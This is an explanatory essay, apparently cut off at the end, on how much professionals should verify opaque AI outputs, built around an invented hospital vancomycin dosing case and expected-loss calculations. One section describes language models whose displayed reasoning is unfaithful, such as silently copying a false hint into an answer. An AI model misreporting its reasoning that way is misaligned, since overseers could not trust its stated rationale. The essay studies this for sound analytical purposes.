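# How much to verify an unexplained AI output before acting on it

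## What counts as verifying an AI output whose reasons are hidden?

Verifying an AI output means checking it against something independent of the system that produced it, such as a source document, a recalculation or a test. Doctors, lawyers, lenders and public officials increasingly act on what AI systems predict, recommend or write, often without being able to see why a system gave its answer. Employers, courts and regulators have to decide how much checking to require of these professionals. This is difficult partly because people use "check", "trust" and "opaque" for several different things.

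An invented case can illustrate most of the distinctions. A hospital pharmacist looks after a patient in intensive care who is receiving 1,000 mg of the antibiotic vancomycin every twelve hours. Dosing software that draws on the patient's electronic record recommends raising each dose to 1,500 mg but gives no reason. The case is realistic. *Nephrocast-V* describes a machine-learning model that predicts vancomycin levels in critically ill adults two days ahead, to help clinical pharmacists choose doses. *Artificial Intelligence in the Fight Against Antimicrobial Resistance* explains that too little of such a drug raises the risk that treatment fails and resistant bacteria survive, while too much can be toxic. The pharmacist has until the next dose to accept the recommendation, reject it or look further.

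### Review and verification

The quickest response is to read the message and judge whether 1,500 mg looks reasonable for a seriously ill adult, which it does. This is review, which means reading an output and judging whether it looks acceptable without an independent check. Review would catch a recommendation of 15,000 mg, but it would probably miss a dose of 1,500 mg for someone whose kidneys have begun to fail, because the number by itself looks ordinary. To verify the recommendation, the pharmacist has to work out a dose from independent sources, such as the laboratory's latest kidney-function result and the hospital's own dosing formula, and compare the two doses.

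Checks can be more or less independent. *Independent Double Checks*, guidance from the US patient-safety body the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), requires two people to check separately, neither knowing the other's result. In its example of a bad check, a nurse holds up a syringe and a vial, states the dose and asks a colleague to confirm it, so the colleague already has the answer. A pharmacist who reads "1,500 mg" before calculating is in much the same position.

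ISMP also distinguishes errors that come from one person, such as a slip in arithmetic, from errors that come from the surroundings, such as a confusing label. A second checker will rarely repeat the slip but may well misread the same label. Likewise, if someone entered the wrong weight for a patient in the electronic record, the software and a pharmacist who recalculates from that record will get the same wrong dose, so their agreement proves very little. Weighing the patient again would expose the mistake.

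A check also has to specify what is being checked. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Understanding when a check adds value to medication processes* describes a check as cross-referencing information so that the outcome matches the instruction or documentation, and it leaves clinical safety outside its scope. By that standard, the pharmacist could confirm that the order, the label and the syringe all read 1,500 mg, which would verify the transcription but not the recommendation itself. ISMP's checklist also covers whether the dose suits the patient's weight, age and laboratory values, whether the formula is the right one, and whether the test results belong to this patient.

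Rochia (2026), in *Don't Trust. Verify*, an opinion piece for compliance professionals, uses "verification" more narrowly, to mean examining the process behind an output: its inputs, its assumptions and the alternatives the system considered. Rochia makes a fair point that people may approve a fluent answer just because it sounds plausible. But under that definition, nobody could verify the output of a system whose process they can't examine, so the question of how much to verify an unexplained output would have no useful answer. Defining verification as a check independent of the system avoids this problem, because a pharmacist, for example, can recalculate a dose without knowing how the software reached it.

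### Doubting, checking and relying

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on how people handle false information from chatbots and similar tools. It distinguishes three things that studies often treat as one. Skepticism is recognising that a response may be wrong or may need checking. Verification is checking the response against one or more other sources. Reliance is whether the response affects what the person decides.

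Doubt, verification and rejection can each occur without the others. The pharmacist may doubt the higher dose but, with six other patients waiting, approve it anyway. Or the pharmacist may distrust the software on principle, reject its dose and keep the old one without opening the chart. A pharmacist who routinely recalculates every vancomycin dose verifies this one without feeling any particular doubt about it. A warning label can therefore make people wary without changing how they check.

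According to Blanchard and colleagues, a person may doubt a response because of something in it, such as an implausible number, or because they know that a category of content, such as numerical claims or medical guidance, tends to be error-prone or consequential. The second reason matters more when errors look normal, as 1,500 mg does.

They also distinguish attempted from successful verification. The pharmacist can open the wrong patient's chart, read yesterday's kidney result instead of today's, or use a formula too coarse to reveal the problem. The pharmacist can even consult everything relevant and still follow the bad advice. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) mentions that human factors research calls this "looking but not seeing". An audit log showing that the pharmacist opened the right page would record only an attempt. The detection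 rate, the share of wrong outputs that a given check catches, has to be measured separately.

### Where opacity comes from

Opacity is the degree to which the person acting on an output cannot see why the system gave that particular output. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), a philosophical paper on machine learning in astronomy, cites a distinction between not knowing why a network gives a certain output for a certain input and not knowing why training produced the network's settings. The pharmacist faces the first problem, and a full history of the software's training would not explain its recommendation for this patient.

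Opacity also depends on the user, since a system may be understandable in principle but opaque in practice to the people who use it (*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, 2026). The standard classification, from Jenna Burrell in 2016, distinguishes three forms of opacity. *Data over dialogue* (2025) applies them to medical machine learning and calls them intentional concealment, technical illiteracy and cognitive mismatch.

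Under concealment, the vendor could publish the dosing rule but chooses to keep it secret, so disclosure would solve the problem. Under technical illiteracy, the vendor has published everything, and a specialist in modelling drug levels could follow it, but the ward pharmacist cannot. Training or a call to the specialist would help. Cognitive mismatch is a more fundamental obstacle, because the model reaches its output through a mass of numerical relationships that do not translate into reasons a person could follow. Its developers are no better placed to follow them than the pharmacist.

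Organisations have some control over which form of opacity they accept. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that whoever chooses an algorithm also chooses how inscrutable it will be, that opaque models often perform only slightly better than explainable ones, and that claims of technical opacity therefore deserve some suspicion. For example, a hospital may be right that nobody can explain its dosing software, but it may also have been able to choose an explainable product.

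Systems built on language models add a source of opacity that is easy to miss because they display reasons. Suppose the software had added the line "increase advised because the last blood level was below target". That line may be true of the patient and still have played no part in producing the recommendation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines the step-by-step reasoning that language models write out before an answer, and sets conditions for calling it faithful. The steps must matter, so that replacing one with its negation would change the answer; the conclusion must depend on the steps; and the account must include every critical cause. The paper adds logical soundness with a reservation, since a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately.

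Their example is a right triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm, whose perimeter is 30 cm. If the user's prompt contains a false hint that the three sides add up to 32, a model may copy 32 into its last step and never mention the hint. A reader would see a calculation, even though the answer came from the hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) does cite work suggesting that displayed reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs the written steps to do the task. But users can find faithful and unfaithful rationales equally convincing.

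### Why opacity and checkability differ

Checkability is how easily and reliably someone can test an output, whether or not they know the reasons for it. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, show that an output can be easy to check even when its reasons are hidden. In their main example, an AI system reports that a maze has a route from entrance to exit and highlights one. A person can confirm this by tracing the route with a finger, without knowing how the system searched. They compare this with a well-known class of problems in computer science whose solutions take very long to find but very little time to confirm, such as colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match.

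It is also common to see how an output was produced but be unable to check whether it is right. A court might use a short points table to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Everyone can see how the score was calculated, but no one can test the prediction before the judge has to decide. Similarly, software that highlights the words that led it to classify a hotel review as fake reveals something about its process but doesn't show whether the review is fake. Fok and Weld argue that the faithfulness of an explanation is largely irrelevant to the quality of individual decisions, and that what matters is whether it helps a person confirm the answer. The triangle example partly supports their view, since anyone can check the answer by adding 5, 12 and 13, whatever the model did internally.

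Opacity often makes an output harder to check. If the dosing software displayed the weight it had used, the pharmacist could compare it with the reading on the scales in seconds. But opacity and checkability are still different properties, so a rule that addresses one may not address the other.

Some outputs are also easier to check than others, and a vancomycin dose falls somewhere in the middle. The pharmacist can recalculate it with the hospital's formula, but if the software is good because it uses patterns the formula ignores, a disagreement doesn't show which is wrong. A blood test after the new dose would be far more informative, but it would come too late to prevent a wrong first dose and could only limit the harm.

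### Stakes and automation bias

Stakes are the size and reversibility of the harm that follows if someone acts on a wrong output. Severity is the most familiar part. In Lyell and colleagues' study of prescribing, a clinical pharmacist graded errors as significant, serious or potentially lethal. Reversibility can matter as much, because a high drug level that falls once the pharmacist withholds a dose is a different harm from permanent kidney damage. The number of people affected also matters. A wrong recommendation for one patient is less serious than a wrong setting that changes the dose for every patient on the drug.

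The stakes don't indicate how likely an output is to be wrong, or how hard the error is to find. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service recommends asking separately how severe a consequence would be and how easy it would be to detect. Refusing the output can also be unsafe, because if the software is right about the vancomycin, leaving the dose unchanged leaves an infection undertreated.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output, or on the absence of one, instead of searching for evidence oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes the usual formal definition from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, which describes automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the person follows wrong advice, as when the pharmacist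 raises a dose that should have stayed the same. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the system failed to flag it, as when the patient's kidneys deteriorate, the software displays nothing, and the pharmacist does nothing. Errors of omission are hard to cover with a rule about checking outputs, because there is no output to trigger the check.

### Measuring reliance

Overreliance and underreliance are behaviours, the first being to follow wrong outputs and the second to reject right ones. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, stress that a person can distrust a bank adviser and still deliberately choose to follow the advice as the best option. Asking people how much they trust a system is therefore a poor way to learn whether they rely on it correctly.

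Counting final decisions has a weakness as well. When a pharmacist ends up agreeing with correct advice, an observer cannot tell whether the advice helped or the pharmacist would have got there alone. Schemmer and colleagues solve this by having people record their own answer first, then see the AI's, then decide. Two measures follow:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): of the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
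- Relative self-reliance (RSR): of the cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Suppose the pharmacist considers 100 patients and, before looking at the software, notes whether each patient's dose needs changing. The numbers below are made up.

| First answers | Patients | After seeing the software's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | Right in all 60 |
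| Pharmacist wrong, software right | 20 | Switches in 14, stays wrong in 6 |
| Pharmacist right, software wrong | 15 | Keeps the right answer in 9, gives it up in 6 |
| Both wrong | 5 | Wrong in all 5 |

RAIR is 14 out of 20, or 70%, and RSR is 9 out of 15, or 60%. The pharmacist finishes with 83 right answers, compared with 75 alone and 80 for the software alone. Neither RAIR nor RSR means much by itself, because someone who always follows the software scores 100% on RAIR and 0% on RSR, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse. Anyone who switches equally often whether the software is right or wrong will have two scores that add up to about 100%. The pharmacist's add up to 130%, which indicates some ability to tell good advice from bad.

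RSR differs from the detection rate, however. The software was wrong about 20 patients and the pharmacist rejected its answer for 9 of them, so the detection rate is 45%, while the RSR is 60%. The RSR is higher because it leaves out the five patients about whom both the software and the pharmacist were wrong. Schemmer and colleagues exclude such cases because, when the two answers match, it is impossible to tell which one the person relied on. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reports that an older convention counts them as overreliance. Of the 22 studies it reviews, ten used RAIR and nine used RSR. The excluded errors can still harm patients, and because the pharmacist's own judgement agrees with them, only an outside source, such as a fresh blood test, is likely to reveal them.

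### What a verification norm specifies

A verification norm is a rule about who must check what, against which source, before acting. "A human must review the recommendation" is incomplete because it names no source, and a pharmacist could comply by reading the screen. A complete norm might require the ward pharmacist to recalculate any increased vancomycin dose before releasing it, using a measured weight and the laboratory's latest kidney result but not the software's figure. A norm can be made stricter if it covers more outputs, requires a source that shares fewer errors with the system, or involves a second person.

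Whether verification should become more demanding as stakes rise is a separate question from whether it should do so as opacity rises. To isolate opacity, suppose two dosing programs have the same record of errors, both recommend 1,500 mg for the same patient, and the pharmacist can run the same independent tests on each recommendation. One program shows its formula and the other doesn't. Philosophers disagree about whether the hidden formula is by itself a reason to check the second program's recommendation more thoroughly. To isolate stakes, suppose instead that a single program, equally reliable in both cases, recommends a dose of vancomycin for one patient and a dose of a mild antacid for another. It seems obvious that the vancomycin dose should be checked more thoroughly, but how much more depends on how much time and money the check takes, how many errors it catches, and how often trained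 people let wrong outputs through.

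## How much checking does the arithmetic of expected loss call for?

A check pays for itself when, on average, it prevents more loss than it costs. Suppose a system is wrong at rate e, a check catches a share d of its errors, and each error that gets through does harm L. Acting without the check then loses e × L per case on average. With the check, errors get through at the lower rate e × (1 − d), but every case also bears the cost of checking. Subtracting one total from the other gives the basic rule, which is that a check pays when

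error rate × detection rate × avoidable loss > cost of the check.

The expected loss includes only harm that this check would prevent and a later one wouldn't. If a blood test after the first vancomycin dose would reveal a mistake in time to prevent kidney damage, only the harm done before that test counts. That loss has to be weighed against both the pharmacist's wages and the ten minutes the pharmacist could have spent on another patient's dose.

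If a check catches every error, the rule is that checking is worthwhile when the error rate exceeds the cost of the check as a share of the loss. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies this to AI answers that can be released or sent for review. If an answer has a 30% chance of being faulty, review is worthwhile when it costs 20% of the loss it prevents, but not when it costs 40%. Real reviewers miss some errors, and *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) allows for this in a rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. That rule is equivalent to the basic one. Human review is worthwhile only if the probability that the output is wrong exceeds the error rate that remains after review plus the cost of review as a share of the loss.

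### The vancomycin dose in numbers

The pharmacist's case uses arbitrary units that put money, time and health on one scale. The software's dose is right 95% of the time, and a right dose is worth 500. Review, a quick read of the recommendation, costs 100 and catches half of the wrong doses. Verification, a full recalculation from a measured weight and the laboratory's latest kidney result, costs 400 and catches 99%. Ignoring the software is worth 0, and so is any dose the pharmacist rejects after a check.

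| Loss if a wrong dose gets through | No check | Quick read | Recalculation | Not using the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 425 | 350 | 74.5 | 0 |
| 10,000 | −25 | 125 | 70 | 0 |
| 100,000 | −4,525 | −2,125 | 25 | 0 |
| 200,000 | −9,525 | −4,625 | −25 | 0 |

If acting on a wrong dose loses 10,000, the quick read has an expected value of 125. Right doses contribute 0.95 × 500 = 475. Half of the 5% of doses that are wrong go undetected, which subtracts 0.025 × 10,000 = 250, and the reading itself subtracts another 100.

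As the loss from an error rises, the best choice changes from no check to a quick read at 4,000, to recalculation at about 12,250, and to not using the software's dose at all at 150,000. Recalculation is better than no check from a loss of about 8,080, but it must also beat the quick read, which catches half of the errors for a quarter of the cost. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) gives the general rule that a stronger check is worth its extra cost only if the extra errors it catches, multiplied by the loss from each, at least equal that cost.

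So higher stakes do not always call for more checking. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, prove a similar result for AI agents that act on stored information, such as a customer's old shipping address. As the harm from a mistake rises and everything else stays the same, the best policy can change from acting to checking, and then to declining without a check. This happens because a check has value only if its result could change what the agent does next.

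The recalculation illustrates both reasons for declining. Because it misses 1% of errors, even a confirmed dose is too dangerous to give once the loss exceeds 950,000, so recalculating would be pointless. Between 150,000 and 950,000, a confirmed dose would be worth giving, but recalculating costs more than the pharmacist can expect to gain from it. A perfect recalculation would be worthwhile however high the loss, because it would cost 400 and secure an average benefit of 475.

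Doctors face the same problem with diagnostic tests. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* considers patients in Uganda who may have tuberculosis. If a doctor's suspicion is so strong that even a negative result would leave the disease likely enough to treat, the doctor should treat without testing.

Wang and colleagues also tested their approach on simulated tasks in which an agent used software tools. A policy of checking everything had a harm rate of 28%, compared with 7% for a policy that selected checks by their value and could decline to act. The selective policy also spent about 38% less on checks. But it acted in only 44% of cases, compared with 63% for the policy of checking everything, so some of the reduction in harm came from acting less often.

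### When the reasons are hidden

Suppose the hospital can choose between two equally accurate versions of the software. One displays the weight, kidney result and formula behind each dose, and the other displays only "1,500 mg". The recalculation works equally well for both, because the pharmacist gets the inputs from elsewhere. The quick read works better with the first version, because a pharmacist who sees "95 kg" beside a frail patient's name may spot the mistake immediately, but has little chance of spotting it from the dose alone.

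If hiding the reasons cuts the quick read's detection rate from 50% to 10%, its value at a loss of 10,000 falls from 125 to −75. Recalculation, still worth 70, becomes the best choice. At a loss of 1,000 nothing changes, because acting without a check was best already. The full pattern is less obvious:

| Loss if a wrong dose gets through | Best choice, reasons visible | Best choice, reasons hidden |
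|---|---|---|
| Below 4,000 | No check | No check |
| 4,000 to 8,080 | Quick read | No check |
| 8,080 to 12,250 | Quick read | Recalculation |
| 12,250 to 150,000 | Recalculation | Recalculation |
| Above 150,000 | Not using the output | Not using the output |

Opacity therefore changes which check is worth doing, and sometimes means that no check is. For losses between 8,080 and 12,250, the pharmacist should switch from a quick read to a recalculation. Between 4,000 and 8,080, opacity makes the quick read useless and recalculation is still too expensive, so the pharmacist should stop checking. At a loss of 6,000, this lowers the value of the hospital's best option from 225 to 175. A rule requiring more checking would lower it further, to 105 with a quick read or 72 with a recalculation. The hospital would do better to obtain the missing inputs from the vendor or find a cheaper independent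 test. Between 12,250 and 150,000, the pharmacist recalculates whether or not the reasons are visible, and above 150,000 the pharmacist ignores the software's dose in both cases.

These results depend on the assumed detection rates. At a loss of 10,000, the quick read is a better choice than recalculation only if it catches at least 39% of errors, and we would need experiments to find out whether trained readers catch that many. Displaying reasons does not guarantee a higher detection rate, since a fluent but false explanation could make the pharmacist less likely to catch the error than a bare number would.

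Hiding the reasons could also raise the cost of the recalculation, for example if the pharmacist had to work out which of several blood tests the software had used. If the cost rose from 400 to 480 and the loss was 10,000, every way of using the software would have a negative value, and the pharmacist should ignore it.

### False alarms

In the examples so far, the checks never reject a right dose. A real reader sometimes will, particularly if the software's accuracy comes from noticing patterns that the reader doesn't. Suppose the quick read catches half of the wrong doses but also rejects 30% of the right ones. Those rejections lose 0.3 × 475 = 142.5, so at a loss of 10,000 the expected value of the quick read falls from 125 to −17.5. That is slightly better than acting unchecked, at −25, but worse than never consulting the software.

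To allow for this, the basic rule has to require that a check prevent enough loss to cover both its own cost and the value of the correct outputs it rejects. In the example, the check prevents a loss of 250 and costs 100 + 142.5 = 242.5.

An instruction to "be more sceptical" can therefore backfire. If it raises the quick read's detection rate from 50% to 70% but also makes the pharmacist reject 30% of correct doses, the value at a loss of 10,000 falls from 125 to 82.5, even though the pharmacist catches more errors. Recalculating the rejected doses instead of discarding them doesn't always solve the problem. When the quick read catches half of the errors, the pharmacist would have to recalculate 31% of all doses, at an average cost of 124 per recommendation. The total value would be −1.5, compared with 70 from recalculating every dose.

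### Sending only the doubtful outputs for a full check

The calculations above treat every recommendation as equally likely to be wrong. If some are visibly more doubtful than others, the pharmacist can recalculate only those.

Medicine has used this idea for decades. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* explains that Pauker and colleagues described a model with two thresholds in 1980. The doctor neither tests nor treats if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, tests if it is between the two, and treats without testing if it is above the upper one. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* gives formulas for the thresholds that account for missed cases and false alarms. The thresholds also depend on how much harm a mistake would do. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that doctors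 may treat malaria when it isn't very probable, because it is lethal and needs quick action, but want near-certainty before starting chemotherapy.

Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, apply a similar policy to AI outputs. A cheap check, such as a second AI model's rating, gives each output a score between 0 and 1. The policy rejects outputs with low scores, accepts those with high scores and sends the rest for a costly check, which the authors treat as always correct. They first assume that the scores are calibrated, so that 90% of the outputs scored 0.9 are right. At each score, the policy chooses the cheapest of three options. If the costly check costs 1, wrongly accepting an output costs a, and wrongly rejecting one costs b, then an output with score w has these expected costs:

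- accepting it costs a × (1 − w);
- rejecting it costs b × w;
- checking it costs 1.

Accepting has a lower expected loss than checking when w is above 1 − 1/a, and rejecting has a lower expected loss than checking when w is below 1/b. For the pharmacist, a recalculation costs 400 and wrongly rejecting a dose loses 500, so b is 1.25 and the rejection threshold is 80%. If accepting a wrong dose loses 10,000, a is 25 and the acceptance threshold is 96%. If it loses 100,000, the acceptance threshold rises to 99.6%, and many more doses need recalculating. If it loses only 1,000, the acceptance threshold falls to 60%, below the rejection threshold, so no dose is worth recalculating. The pharmacist should then accept doses with more than a 67% chance of being right.

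Checking only the less reliable recommendations can save a lot. Suppose the dosing software's confidence scores divide its recommendations into two equal groups, one right 99% of the time and the other 91%, keeping the overall rate at 95%. If an error loses 10,000, the pharmacist should use the safer group unchecked, which is worth 395 per dose, and recalculate the riskier group, which is worth 46, for an average of 220.5. Without the scores, the pharmacist could get at most 125 per dose if the software's reasons were visible and 70 if they were hidden. In this example, a black box with informative confidence scores is worth more than an explained system without them.

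A confidence score can be well calibrated but useless for deciding what to check. If the software attached "95%" to every dose and 95% of the doses were correct, the score would be perfectly calibrated, but the pharmacist couldn't tell which doses to recalculate. The pharmacist could only check all of them, none of them or a random sample. Kiyani and colleagues therefore distinguish calibration from sharpness, which is how often the scores fall near 0 or 1.

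Disagreement among AI systems can also indicate which answers to check, but it fails when the systems make the same mistakes. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models groups of AI workers that vote on an answer and have a 10% chance of a shared failure. When each worker was wrong 80% of the time during a shared failure, checking the closest votes left 7.9% of final answers wrong, compared with 9.1% for the same number of random checks. When that figure rose to 90%, checking the closest votes left 10.0% wrong, compared with 9.4% for random checks. Checking the closest votes did worse in that case because even unanimous answers were wrong 24% of the time.

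### Learning the thresholds from experience

An organisation will rarely know in advance that its scores are calibrated. Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm, Selective Strong Verification, doesn't need them to be. The organisation decides what share of wrong outputs it can tolerate accepting and what share of right outputs it can tolerate rejecting. The algorithm then adjusts both thresholds as it goes:

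1. If an output's score falls between the thresholds, the algorithm orders the costly check and follows the result.
2. If the score falls outside them, the algorithm accepts or rejects the output without the costly check, except in a small random share of cases.
3. When a costly check finds a wrong output, the acceptance threshold moves. It rises by a large step if the output had scored above it and falls by a small step if not.
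4. When a costly check finds a right output, the rejection threshold moves. It falls by a large step if the output had scored below it and rises by a small step if not.

The random checks get more weight in these adjustments because each represents many similar outputs that nobody checked. Without random checks, the algorithm could end up accepting almost everything because of high scores, and no one would see the errors among the accepted outputs.

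One test of the algorithm used small Sudoku puzzles, with one language model proposing digits, another scoring them and a program checking them against the solution. Checking every move solved 44.2% of the puzzles and took 5.32 checks per puzzle. The algorithm solved 43.1% with 2.87 checks, while relying on the scores alone solved 33.6%. The reduction in checks was smaller on the hardest set of mathematics problems, where the scores separated right from wrong answers less clearly. There the algorithm reached 60% accuracy with 2 checks per problem, compared with 63.5% and 2.8 when every answer was checked.

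Error rates in the experiments settled close to their targets, but the formal guarantee is much looser. It allows the error rate to exceed the target by a margin that shrinks as wrong outputs accumulate. Suppose the algorithm randomly checks one in ten of the outputs it would otherwise accept or reject directly. At 95% confidence, one part of the margin alone is still about 30 percentage points after 1,000 wrong outputs. Software that is wrong 5% of the time would take about 20,000 outputs to produce that many wrong ones.

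The guarantee also covers only the average over all cases, as the authors acknowledge. A hospital could meet its overall target while accepting wrong doses far more often for patients with failing kidneys than for everyone else.

### When nobody knows the error rate

Suppose the pharmacist doesn't know the software's error rate but thinks it is equally likely to be 1% or 9%. For a single dose, this uncertainty doesn't change the decision. Howard (1988), in *Uncertainty about Probability*, argues that for a single event, logical consistency requires using the average of the possible probabilities, which here is 5%. At a loss of 10,000, acting unchecked would be worth 395 if the error rate were 1% and −445 if it were 9%. The average is −25, as before, and the quick read (with reasons visible) is still the best choice. *When Is Uncertainty About Uncertainty Worth Characterizing?* likewise argues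 that describing uncertainty about probabilities often adds nothing to a decision.

But the true error rate does matter if the pharmacist will use the software again. A pharmacist who knew the rate could stop checking if it were 1% and recalculate every dose if it were 9%, which would raise the average value per dose from 125 to 220.5. Recalculating 100 doses would almost always show which rate was correct, since it should turn up about one error at 1% and nine at 9%. This would cost 5,500 more than 100 quick reads, but the better decisions would make up for that within about 60 further doses.

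The sample can include AI checks as well as human ones. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for testing whether a rate, such as the share of faulty outputs, is at an acceptable or an unacceptable level. The method combines cheap AI judgments with selective human ones, and in simulations it cost up to 39% less than the cheaper of using only humans or only AI. When nobody knows how the AI judge errs, the method starts with a pilot sample that both humans and the AI judge.

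When the error rate is uncertain, finding an error in one case also changes the estimated probability of an error in the next. In Howard's example, the failure of one nuclear power plant can significantly raise the probability of failure that an analyst should assign to another. If the dosing software's error rate were known to be 5%, finding one wrong dose would not change the probability of an error in the next. If the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, one wrong dose makes the higher rate 90% likely and raises the chance of an error in the next dose from 5% to 8.2%. At a loss of 10,000, this increase changes the best choice from a quick read to recalculation.

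Shared errors also change how harm is distributed. Over 1,000 doses, a known 5% rate produces about 50 wrong doses. The uncertain rate produces either about 10 or 90, and a hospital that could treat 50 injured patients might be overwhelmed by 90. The expected loss for each dose understates this danger, because the harm from each additional error depends on how many others occur. Lonkar warns of a similar problem in financial records, where invoices from one supplier are not necessarily independent observations. If the software misreads that supplier's layout, a hundred of its invoices may contain the same error.

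*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* models a chain of AI agents in which each step may inherit an error from the previous step or add a new one. If each step adds errors at a rate of 5% and a check on its input catches half of the inherited ones, about 9.5% of outputs are eventually wrong. If the check catches only 10%, about 34% are. A weak check does far more harm in a chain than in a single decision, because each missed error becomes part of the next step's input.

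### Why workers check less than institutions want

The calculations so far apply when the person deciding whether to check bears the whole loss, but a pharmacist usually doesn't. Suppose a wrong dose causes the patient and the hospital a total loss of 10,000, but the pharmacist personally feels only a tenth of that. The quick read prevents an average loss of 250 overall but only 25 for the pharmacist, who still has to put in effort worth 100. A pharmacist who considered only their own loss and effort would skip the read.

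Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, build a mathematical model of this problem. A worker decides whether to do a task by hand or delegate it to an AI system and, after delegating, how much effort s to put into checking. If the check finds an error, the worker redoes the task. The authors define a verification surplus, which is what the worker personally gains from checking:

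Φ(s) = (1 − p_a) × [(b + ℓ) × p_w − C_w] × φ(s) − C_v(s)

Here 1 − p_a is the chance that the AI is wrong. The bracket is the worker's gain from finding an error. It equals the chance p_w that the worker's own attempt succeeds, times the sum of the benefit b of success and the avoided penalty ℓ for failure, minus the cost C_w of redoing the task. At effort s, the detection rate is φ(s) and the cost of checking is C_v(s). The worker chooses the effort that maximizes Φ. This is the basic rule, except that the loss is the worker's own and redoing the task has a cost.

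The institution has a similar formula, but it gains and loses more from the outcome and may count only part of the worker's effort. In the main example, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the institution, which counts only 30% of the worker's effort. The AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. Workers' checking skill and their efficiency at manual work each range from 0 to 1. A worker of average efficiency (0.5) who delegates will not check at all unless their checking skill exceeds about 0.18, but the institution would want some checking from anyone whose skill exceeded about 0.02.

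Small differences between workers can produce abrupt changes in behaviour. In the model, a worker's net gain from delegating is proportional to how much they delegate, so the best choice is to delegate everything or nothing. A worker with an efficiency of 0.8 and a checking skill below about 0.35 does every task by hand and succeeds 75% of the time. Just above that skill level, the worker delegates every task, puts considerable effort into checking, and succeeds about 74% of the time. The worker gains slightly overall by saving effort, but the institution loses, even though the worker has become a better checker.

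A better AI system can cause the same problem. If the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, workers with efficiencies between 0.72 and 0.86 and little checking skill switch from working by hand to accepting the AI's output unchecked, and their success rate falls from 75% to 70%. These workers know exactly how accurate the AI is and respond rationally, so the drop doesn't depend on laziness or automation bias. In a version of the model where workers overestimate the AI's accuracy, quality falls for a wider range of workers.

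One remedy is to give workers a larger share of the benefit from success, but this has mixed effects in the model. Another is to reward them directly for observable checking, which works better. It increases checking and reduces the number of situations in which AI makes the institution worse off. But the model assumes that more effort always finds more errors. A hospital that rewarded pharmacists for opening the laboratory page might get more opened pages without catching more wrong doses.

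The model also leaves out false alarms, and the paper's example with real data shows that this matters. The paper estimates the model's quantities for one clinician reading chest X-rays, who got 44.7% of 38 cases fully right alone and 39.5% with the AI. The AI alone got 36.8%. The estimates exclude cases in which the AI was right and the clinician's reading was wrong, which made up 4.9% of the total and are the cases in which a check does harm. The exercise is meant to illustrate how to apply the model and doesn't estimate how large these effects are in any profession.

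### Where the arithmetic fails

Calculating expected loss requires an estimate of the harm, but a rough one is often enough. In the pharmacist's case, recalculation is best for any loss between about 12,250 and 150,000, so an estimate of 40,000 could be too high or too low by a factor of three without changing the decision. In other cases nobody can estimate the harm even roughly, for example when an AI system recommends a treatment whose side effects might appear decades later.

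Unknown probabilities create a related dispute. For a single decision, Howard's advice to use the average treats a carefully measured 5% error rate and a 5% guess as equivalent, but many people don't. The *Decision under Uncertainty survey* (2019) describes the standard example, in which people can bet on the colour of a ball drawn from one of two urns. They know the proportions of black and white in one urn but not in the other. Many prefer to bet on the known urn whether the winning colour is black or white. No set of probabilities can justify both preferences, since the unknown urn can't be less likely to produce black and also less likely to produce white. A strict follower of expected value has to call these people irrational, which some philosophers and economists find too drastic. If their caution is reasonable, a pharmacist may also be justified in checking an untested system more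 carefully than a tested one with the same average error rate, even for a single dose.

Irreversible harm is another difficulty for expected-loss calculations, which treat a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 100,000 as equivalent to a certain loss of 100. A hospital can recover from many small losses, but a patient can't recover from death. Wang and colleagues therefore add a separate limit on the probability of serious harm. In the pharmacist's case, a dose that passes recalculation still has about a 0.05% chance of being wrong. If the loss from a wrong dose is set at 100,000, giving the dose has the better expected value. A hospital that allowed no more than a 0.01% chance of a fatal dose would refuse, or require a second independent check. Lonkar proposes a similar safeguard for document-reading software, which would have to meet a separate error limit for each critical item, such as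 amounts and account identifiers, so that high accuracy elsewhere can't offset misplaced decimal points.

The calculation also adds up the gains and losses of different people. A benefits office might find that skipping checks has a net benefit because it saves thousands of applicants a few days' waiting, even though it wrongly cuts off a handful of families. If those families have a right to a correct decision, other people's shorter waits don't cancel that right. An office that accepts this has to set a minimum level of checking regardless of the total, and can use expected loss only to decide what checking to add beyond that minimum.

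## Does opacity by itself call for more checking?

In the expected-loss calculations, the stakes directly affect how much checking is worthwhile. Opacity matters only indirectly, because hidden reasons can make a check weaker or harder to carry out. Many people think opacity matters more than this. They feel that a doctor who follows a recommendation without knowing the reasons for it has done something questionable, even if tests show that the software is accurate. Whether they are right depends on what purpose reasons serve, a question that an older dispute about stakes helps to answer.

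### How stakes raise the standard of evidence

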